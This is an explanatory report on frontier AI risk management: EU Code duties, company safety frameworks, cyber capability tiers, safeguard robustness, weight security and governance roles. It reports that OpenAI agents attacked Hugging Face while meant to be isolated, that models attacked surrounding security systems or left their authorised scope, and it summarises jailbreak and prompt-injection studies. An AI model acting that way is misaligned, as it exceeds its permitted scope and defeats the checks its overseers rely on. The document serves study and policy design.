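Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0. For most purposes that is the company's choice, but the Code requires risk tiers for cyber offence, so Anthropic needs a cyber tier in the framework it gives the AI Office.

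### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, about seven months after the company's first High model.

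The evidence came from benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, the model found and used two flaws nobody had known about. In the expert assessments, it built a complete attack that escaped from a well-protected browser, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

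OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system may not count as many. But if a developer is unsure which tier applies, choosing the higher one is the safer mistake.

OpenAI acted before it reached that conclusion, pausing some frontier training for two weeks and holding back a large training run until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening safeguards during training: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These steps are close to what Measure 4.2 requires when a developer can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

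In September OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release Astra, with tighter limits on the model's advanced cyber abilities. It published test results for the safeguards, but not an estimate of the harm that would remain or how much harm it would accept. Outsiders can more easily check whether Astra reached Critical than whether the remaining risk is small enough.

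The decision also creates a problem under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but Astra has reached Critical, the higher of the two cyber levels in OpenAI's published framework. OpenAI may have defined another tier in the version it gives the AI Office, but if it hasn't, it needs to add one.

The next decision was against release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Exceeding that scope is a propensity rather than a capability, so a company that relied only on capability tiers might not have had a rule for it. OpenAI had previously cited Astra's behaviour on this same property in the model's favour. In tests that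 tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a hard task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

### Anthropic's policy and Measure 4.2

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in 2023, describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company still promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including at least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now presents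 its more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone.

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, accepts in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pledge makes a release with unacceptable risk more likely, and that other companies will use it as an excuse, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They also say the old version gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could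 force it into expensive safeguards or a pause. The Code creates the same incentive, which is a good argument for tiers that outsiders can measure.

Taken alone, the new policy doesn't satisfy Measure 4.2, which has no exception for what competitors do. If Anthropic concluded that a model's risks were unacceptable and went ahead because its rivals would do so anyway, it would break a commitment it made by signing the Code. But Anthropic writes that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents, and Williams and Freund mention a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. Whether the company meets Measure 4.2 depends on those documents and on what it does when they conflict with the new policy.

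A developer could also account for competitors earlier in the calculation, by including their models in the baseline. The invented case compares the agent with a world without AI, but suppose a rival's model has already raised the attackers' success rate to 2.8%. The new agent then adds only 0.2 percentage points, or €4 million a year before safeguards, a tenth of the original figure. The rival can make the same argument about its own next model. Each release looks nearly harmless, even though attackers succeed about three times as often as they did before either model existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

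The Code doesn't clearly prohibit such a baseline, because developers choose their own criteria. But they must justify how those criteria keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office should not be persuaded by a justification that every company could use in turn.

### Should the limit be a capability or an amount of risk?

Murray and colleagues object to the usual practice of tying safeguards to capability thresholds because, unless someone measures the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Two companies could adopt OpenAI's Critical level word for word even if one would tolerate €10 million of added harm a year and the other €10 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies it studied below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable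 condition. The scores cover only what the companies had written by 2025, not what they do.

The argument for capability thresholds is that the alternative, a limit on estimated harm, works less well than it seems to. A company that wants to release its agent can probably find some reason to lower its estimate of the number of criminal groups from 50 to 40, and few outsiders could prove it wrong, whereas they can repeat a test on a practice network. The tenfold gap between human and simulated experts also suggests that any estimate of harm would be far less precise than a limit of €10 million.

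Anterola and colleagues, following earlier work by Koessler and colleagues, propose a compromise in which developers use risk models to decide where to set a capability threshold, but a test result still triggers the safeguards. Their lowest cyber threshold is a success rate distinguishable from zero on the 32-step practice attack, with a fixed computing budget. This threshold does not depend on their dollar figures being correct.

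They also want to prevent a single lucky run from triggering it, so they require the lower end of the exact confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work, because a single success already puts the lower end above zero. With one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. Requiring two successes, or a lower end above 1%, would do what they intend.

The compromise is sensible, but it leaves the tolerated harm unstated unless developers publish it separately. They could do that now, because they don't need a good estimate of the risk to choose a figure such as €10 million. Governments and the people at risk could then argue about whether the figure is too high. Developers could publish their estimate beside it, with a range as wide as the evidence requires. For biological weapons, that range may be too wide to be useful, and a low capability threshold with a generous margin is probably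 the best available limit.

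## Reducing risk with safeguards and security

Before safeguards, the vulnerability-finding agent in the invented case added €40 million of expected harm a year. To pass with its safety margin, the developer has to remove about 92% of that. It can train the model differently and control how people use it, which the Code calls safety mitigation (Commitment 5). It can also keep thieves from copying the model, which is security mitigation (Commitment 6). A developer needs both, because someone who steals the model can bypass its filters, while a criminal with an ordinary account can misuse it without stealing anything.

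### Safeguards on the model and its use

The Code (Samwald et al.) lists eight examples of safety mitigations and leaves the choice to the developer. Four of them provide most of the protection today.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. It works best for specialised knowledge that few people need, such as how to grow a particular virus, where it mainly disadvantages legitimate researchers in that field. Filtering is a poor fit for the agent, because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. It can also fail when users supply the missing material.

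Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. It is an easy way to stop casual misuse, but the model may also refuse to help a security engineer test her own servers. The knowledge stays in the model, and people can still reach it by fine-tuning or with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its training.

Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read requests and answers and block the suspicious ones. A developer can update a filter without retraining the main model. Filters require extra computation, sacrifice some privacy and produce false alarms. Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in fifty blocked requests would be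 harmful. Filters fail when harmful work looks legitimate, as in the water scenario.

With staged access, the developer first gives the most capable version only to vetted users, then admits more as it learns how people use the model. This excludes people who can't pass the vetting, including volunteers who maintain free software without a company's backing. Attackers can still get access by using stolen accounts or inventing security firms.

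The Code's other examples are less mature. They include tools that help other organisations protect themselves, ways for AI agents to identify themselves to one another, and techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, though nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a whole frontier model.

The developer's safeguards must be robust enough against people trying to defeat them. Under Appendix 3.3, the amount of testing depends on how much the acceptance determination relies on the safeguard. If the agent can't complete any of the practice attacks, its filter needs little testing, but if it completes six in ten, the decision rests almost entirely on the filter. Developers must consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it or switched it off, and how likely it is to weaken over time. The Model Report must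 also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much of the claimed safety comes from the safeguards.

Companies' published plans were uneven when the Future of Life Institute compared them with these measures in late 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time filters and enforcement against individual accounts. xAI had narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons, but did not link its safeguards to its risk thresholds. Anthropic's standards described outcomes in general terms but included no measurable protocols. The institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

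### How well safeguards hold

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without filters against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

People did better than the machine-written attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a version of these filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any dangerous question. In January 2026 the company described a successor that disrupts legitimate users much less, wrongly refusing only about 0.05%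 of ordinary traffic.

The UK's AISI measures how long its experts take to jailbreak models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an amateur, but the four attackers in the water scenario had nine days, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

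Automation may reduce that effort again. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), AISI researchers reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's filters and GPT-5's input filter. The attack triggered many blocked requests, which a company could notice by looking for patterns across requests as well as checking each one separately.

A developer's first test results for its own safeguards deserve some suspicion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Appendix 3.3 requires testing under adversarial pressure, and a test that uses only last year's attacks applies little pressure.

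Agents have a further weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) gives success rates for different numbers of attempts. The right-hand column shows what the rates would be if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance:

| Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
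|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

A developer that published only the first row would make the model look much safer than it is against a patient attacker. The gap in the last row suggests that some targets resist almost every attack while others fail quickly.

Results also depend on the setting, so a single figure for "the safeguards" would hide important differences. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), attackers given 200 attempts never succeeded in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

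The best evidence on data filtering comes from models much smaller than frontier models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and the models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering alone would not be enough for a model that can search the web.

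### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Since every safeguard leaks, developers use several. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that together they miss 1%, but the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If safeguards A and B each miss 10% of requests, the pair misses 1% only if their failures are independent. If B misses 60% of the requests that A misses, the pair misses 6%. If B misses all of them, the pair misses 10%, the same as A alone.

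Filters tend to miss the same requests because some attacks are better than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are clumsy, and each filter misses 2% of those. The other 10% are skilful, and each filter misses 82% of those. Overall, each filter misses (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 82%) = 10%, as before. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, both miss (0.9 × 0.02²) + (0.1 × 0.82²), or about 6.8% of requests, nearly seven times the 1% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. If the skilful method then spreads online and everybody uses it, both filters miss 67%.

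Whether the safeguards work independently could decide the invented case. Suppose refusal training and a filter each remove 80% of the added harm when tested alone. If they are independent, €1.6 million of harm remains, or €4.8 million with the margin of three, and the agent passes. If the filter removes only half of the harm that gets past the refusals, €4 million remains, or €12 million with the margin, and the agent fails.

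In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues built a system of layered safeguards that blocked an existing attack every time on a set of clearly harmful requests. But an attack designed to defeat the layers succeeded 71% of the time.

Developers can make safeguards less likely to fail on the same attacks by choosing ones that rely on different information. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss similar attacks. A filter and an identity check have less in common, though in the water scenario the same false story got past both. Developers should therefore test the whole stack at once and measure the later layers on the attacks that got past the earlier ones.

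### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are its parameters, stored as files. Anyone who has them can run the model on rented chips and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, the developer sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security must withstand.

The security goal must cover insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The goal must also cover any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

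This description closely follows one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that the Code cites as guidance. RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop:

| RAND level | Attacker | Time and budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One capable amateur | Days, up to $1,000 |
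| SL2 | One professional | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | About ten professionals, or an insider | Months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | About 100 professionals with state-level resources | A year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | About 1,000 experts in a leading state's top-priority operation | Years, up to $1 billion |

The Code's minimum is therefore close to SL3. It wouldn't cover the earlier scenario of a foreign intelligence service stealing the agent, unless the developer includes that service in its security goal. Excluding states from the goal would be hard to justify for a model that can break into well-defended systems. Anthropic's 2025 standard nevertheless excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and RAND judged that reaching SL5 would need help from governments. Google DeepMind's framework refers to SL2, SL3 and SL4 but, as the Future of Life Institute notes,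 doesn't specify the measures for each level, because the company expects those measures to change.

Appendix 4 of the Code is much more specific than the section on safety. Developers must keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the copies and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They must limit which people and programs can reach the weights and check those permissions at least every six months. They must also run background checks on staff with access, hire people to attack their defences and keep a team watching for intruders. Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they may phase the measures in as their models become more capable.

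One security measure against model theft is to limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, which works because the model files are so large. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 18 hours. If the company capped outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the copy would take 80 days, giving the security team far more time to notice.

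The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats. Developers must isolate a model so that it can't copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage training. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, makes this threat look less speculative than it did when the Code appeared.

American rules on security are shorter. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it doesn't specify which attackers to defend against or which measures to use. NIST's draft AI 800-1 recommends that developers assess who might want to steal a model and protect it accordingly. Californian law also defines reportable theft narrowly. According to the software industry association BSA (2026), unauthorised access to weights is a critical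 safety incident only if it results in death, injury or loss of property. A theft that nobody has exploited yet would apparently not count, although a warning would be most useful at that stage.

A model is exempt from all the Code's security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief could download the better model for free. But the Code does not define "inferior". An agent that is worse than an open model at most tasks but better at writing exploits is still worth stealing, so the comparison should be made separately for each risk. The exemption also means that when one company publishes a very capable model, other companies no longer have security duties for their weaker models.

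### Korea's order of work and the EU's loop

According to Eichen, developers in Korea rank assessed risks by severity and likelihood and prepare measures for each. The plans then go through a structured approval process, with stricter requirements for higher risks. For the agent, a team leader might approve the plan for reducing invented flaw reports, while the plan for preventing attacks on water companies might need the board's approval. After carrying out the measures, the developer repeats the assessment to confirm that the measures worked.

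The legal force of this procedure is unsettled. MSIT released the final guidelines on 22 January 2026 as a reference instrument that it may revise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*. The draft guidelines were meant to turn a separate notice into methods, examples and forms, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. That notice will be binding, but it was still a draft in August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to postpone it until the whole Act has been reviewed.

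Ranking helps a company decide what to fix first, and the escalating approvals make it harder for a junior manager to accept a severe risk under deadline pressure. The Code has no equivalent rule on who must approve each safeguard, but it is stricter about the result. Each systemic risk and the total risk must be acceptable, so a developer can't leave one risk above its limit just because others rank higher.

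The Code also sends the developer further back, to identification, whereas the Korean procedure in Eichen's account returns only to assessment.

The difference matters when a safeguard creates a risk of its own. Suppose the company keeps records of everything the agent does so that its staff can investigate misuse. The records would describe thousands of unrepaired flaws in customers' software, and a thief who stole them could exploit those flaws without using the agent. A check on whether the monitoring detects misuse would give a good result and miss this risk. Someone who asked again what could go wrong would be more likely to notice it. Korean developers must report newly discovered risks to MSIT within a month, but that duty doesn't cover risks they haven't discovered.

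### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most of the safeguards above then stop working. Users can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and the developer can't close an account or see what people do. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because copies remain on other people's machines. Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that still works, and the evidence for it comes from small models and biology.

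None of the rules discussed here bans open release. The Code treats the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk, and it requires safety mitigations suited to how the developer distributes the model. Its security duties for a model end once the weights are public. The developer must still make the acceptance determination, and for an open model it should assume that users will remove every safeguard they can. On that assumption, the invented agent adds the full €40 million a year, which is four times the tolerance before any margin, so its developer could sell access to it but not release its weights.

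Supporters of open release point out that researchers can study an open model without asking its maker for permission. Under the Code, developers can give outside evaluators access by publishing the model. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. Open models also let smaller companies compete and defenders look for flaws in their code without sending it to anybody.

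Supporters also argue that a release should be judged only by the harm it adds beyond what is already possible without it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration relied partly on this reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), when it recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open models. The argument is sound for a model well behind the most capable open models, but for one that surpasses them it has the same flaw as measuring risk against competitors.

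The strongest objection to releasing a model's weights is that the release is permanent, but the risk assessment behind it can become outdated. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can restrict it the same day. With an open model, every later improvement in scaffolding or fine-tuning works on the copies already in circulation. Open models therefore need a larger safety margin than hosted ones.

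OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's High level. In biology, the fine-tuned model was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. This is the right kind of test for open release, though it shows only what OpenAI's own staff could achieve at the time.

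Korean law raises a different problem of who is responsible for an open model after someone else changes it. A developer that publishes a model below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under Article 32. If another company trains the model further and takes it over the threshold, that company becomes responsible for the whole lifecycle, including original training it never saw. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants to limit the second company's duties to the risks from its own changes. That would be fairer to the second company, but nobody would have to assess the dangers already in the original model.

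Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, which the Code gives as an example of staged access. A company could host the model for some months, learn how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are good enough. With the vulnerability-finding agent, the delay would also give software makers time to fix the flaws the agent can find before attackers have their own copies of it.

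## Managing risk inside the company: frameworks, responsibilities, reports and audits

A company that intends to host its model for some months before publishing the weights needs someone with the authority to keep to that plan if a competitor releases first. It also has to write the plan down so that outsiders can tell if it changes. The Code therefore has developers write a safety framework for all their models and a Model Report for each one, assign responsibility for risk to particular people, and keep records of their decisions. American state laws rely more on publication, and from 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit.

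### The framework and the Model Report

The framework is the company's standing policy, and the Model Report applies it to one model. For the vulnerability-finding agent, the framework might require a request filter and vetted access for any model that can complete one of ten attacks on an undefended practice network. The Model Report would contain the agent's score, a description of its filter and the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

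Much of the framework comes from the earlier steps: the trigger points for lighter tests, the risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and the forecast of when a model will reach the next one. Samwald and colleagues also tell developers to describe who is responsible for what, how they will approve changes to the framework, and whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead with a model. A company may give outsiders no influence, but it has to tell the AI Office if so.

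The framework has two deadlines. The company must confirm it, meaning approve it under its own governance procedures, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. For a company new to these rules, the dates might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company estimates that its planned model will exceed the EU compute threshold |
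| 15 February 2027 | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 March 2027 | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 22 March 2027 | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted framework |
| 1 September 2027 | Release, with the Model Report due the same day |
| 1 March 2028 | First six-monthly update of the Model Report |
| 1 September 2028 | First yearly review of the framework |

The two-week rule alone would have given the company until 18 August. Because it knew about the compute threshold before training, its deadline comes five months earlier, before it knows how the model will perform. That is a good time to set the limits, since nobody can yet adjust them to suit the results.

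The Model Report contains the test results, the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures and the reasons for accepting the risk. The developer must attach any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators, or why it had none. The external evaluators and reviewers keep control over publishing their findings.

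The report also outlines how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how later versions may differ. The developer also reports anything it has learned that affects AI risk more broadly, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. If several developers report the same change, the AI Office can see a trend that no single developer would see.

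A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. In the example, that would move the deadline to 22 September, three weeks after customers got the model.

After release, the developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification. For example, the developer must reassess if an outsider publishes much better scaffolding for the agent. If the developer makes the change itself, for instance by letting each customer run a thousand copies of the agent, it must finish the assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market.

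The six-monthly updates are required only for a company's most capable models. The company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if another model will replace it as the company's most capable within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

In its yearly review of the framework, the company assesses whether the framework will still suit its models over the next 12 months. It also lists every time it broke its own rules and explains why. A serious incident or a failing safeguard can prompt an earlier review. The Code doesn't clearly require the company to send the list of broken rules to the AI Office. But the Office can ask for records of key decisions, so it should ask for that list every year.

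### What developers publish, and what only regulators see

The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Developers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a developer that sees no such need could publish nothing under the Code. The summaries can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the developer's safeguards.

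The American state laws start by requiring developers to publish a safety framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the core duties in Illinois closely resemble those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the framework, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

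Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

| | EU Code | Illinois | South Korea |
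|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for all models | Framework, sent to the AI Office | Framework, published from 2028 | Covered by the guideline on risk management |
| Document on one model | Model Report, due by release | Transparency report, published by release | Results submitted to MSIT within three months |
| Updates | Every six months for the most capable models, and whenever the justification weakens | With each new or substantially modified model | Within one month if a change raises the risk |
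| Internal use | Part of the risk assessment | Summary to a state agency, normally every three months | Part of the lifecycle duty |
| Main reader | AI Office | Public | MSIT |

Publication lets researchers, customers and competitors compare companies' promises, which they can't do when the AI Office holds the files in confidence. But a summary is a poor basis for judging whether the agent is safe. An outsider who reads that the company "assessed cyber risks and applied appropriate mitigations" can't tell whether the agent broke into one practice network or ten. The best arrangement would combine the EU's detailed file with a mandatory public summary.

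### Who owns the risk and who checks

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility into four roles. Companies can arrange them to suit their structure, but the Code presumes that they comply if they follow this pattern:

| Role | Work | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks from the models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
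| Support and monitoring | Helps with risk management, including risk assessments, and monitors it | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not run research or product |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of product should be responsible for a product's risks because that person can change the product. Without that responsibility, the head of product for the vulnerability-finding agent would see every safeguard as another department's demand.

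The same person would be a bad choice to monitor the risk. Suppose the agent completes three of ten attacks two weeks before the planned release, and the testers want another month to find out how much better it could do with more engineering. The head of product has promised the agent to customers and may lose a bonus if it's late. Even an honest person in that position will tend to accept the first result. A chief risk officer with no sales target has much less to lose by insisting on the extra month.

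This separation has limits, because the chief risk officer probably still reports to a chief executive who wants the release, and Measure 8.1 doesn't give the officer a veto. The officer's department may also have carried out the risk assessments it monitors, so somebody else has to provide assurance to the board. In small and medium-sized companies, one board member can take on most of the oversight, and one executive can handle the support and monitoring.

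People in these roles also need staff, money, information and computing power, and the board must oversee how the company allocates these resources. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a risk officer who has to ask the head of research for chips to run a test needs approval from someone whose own work the test may delay.

Outside the EU, the rules are less specific about job roles. Under the Govern function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should document roles and lines of communication and make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. The Korean guidance calls for independent assessors from several disciplines. This mix should help a team notice problems that specialists in one field would miss, but it doesn't necessarily protect the team from pressure from the head of product.

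ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an AI management system with policies, assigned responsibilities, internal audits and regular management reviews. Unlike ISO 31000, it allows certification. A certificate would be reasonable evidence that a company has and runs such a system. The standard sets no limit on the risk from cyberattacks or biological weapons, so two certified companies could still reach opposite decisions about the agent.

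### Staff who raise concerns

Formal roles don't help if the people in them, or the engineers below them, are afraid to speak. Under Measure 8.3, developers should promote a "healthy risk culture". The measure gives examples of its signs: staff can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys show that they know where to raise concerns, the company acts on the reports it receives, and it doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true. These examples aren't fixed duties, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive applies separately.

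Illinois has firmer whistleblower rules. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, or use a contract to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers see the disclosures every quarter, except any in which they are accused.

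"Covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a tester on the risk team, but probably not a sales engineer who notices that a customer's security firm doesn't exist. The sales engineer would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. This definition is too narrow, because the sales engineer may well know more about such customers than the tester does.

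### What companies' frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it addresses with important gaps, and 100% on one it could hardly address better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

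| | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
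| Best score on each criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. In risk analysis, even that company would reach 28%, which suggests that some of the problems are still unsolved. In governance it would reach 75%, against a median of 20%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying practices already in use elsewhere, without any new research.

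The Abu Dhabi company G42 has a management committee for AI risk and commits to annual external audits. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision. Anthropic scored 90% for protecting staff who report that it has broken its own policy. Its protections include a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

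Few companies have the posts that the Code describes. Nine of the 12 scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and at least seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an executive risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this person makes the decisions or checks them. The officer approves training and deployment and also oversees how the company implements its policy. Under the Code, the officer could hold the monitoring role only if somebody else ran research and product.

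No company promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference. The Code partly fills this gap by letting evaluators control publication of their findings, subject to their existing confidentiality agreements. A developer could still try to restrict publication in the contract before work begins.

The scores are low partly because the researchers used a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. Other people would score some passages differently. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write G42's framework. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite. It also leaves out the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, so the scores don't show whether a company satisfies the Code.

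The most important limitation is that a score for a document doesn't measure conduct. A company with careful staff will score badly if its policy is short, and one that promises a great deal will score well even if it does little. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The study also checks only whether a promise exists, not how good it is, so a capability threshold can earn points even if it's set far too high.

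The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss uses 33 indicators in six areas and can also count evidence such as model cards and safety research. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas the framework study puts Meta one point ahead because Meta's written commitments are more explicit. Both rankings can be right because they assess different things. But most of the material outsiders can score is still what the companies chose to release, and checking how a company actually behaves requires somebody with access to it.

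### Audits and pledges

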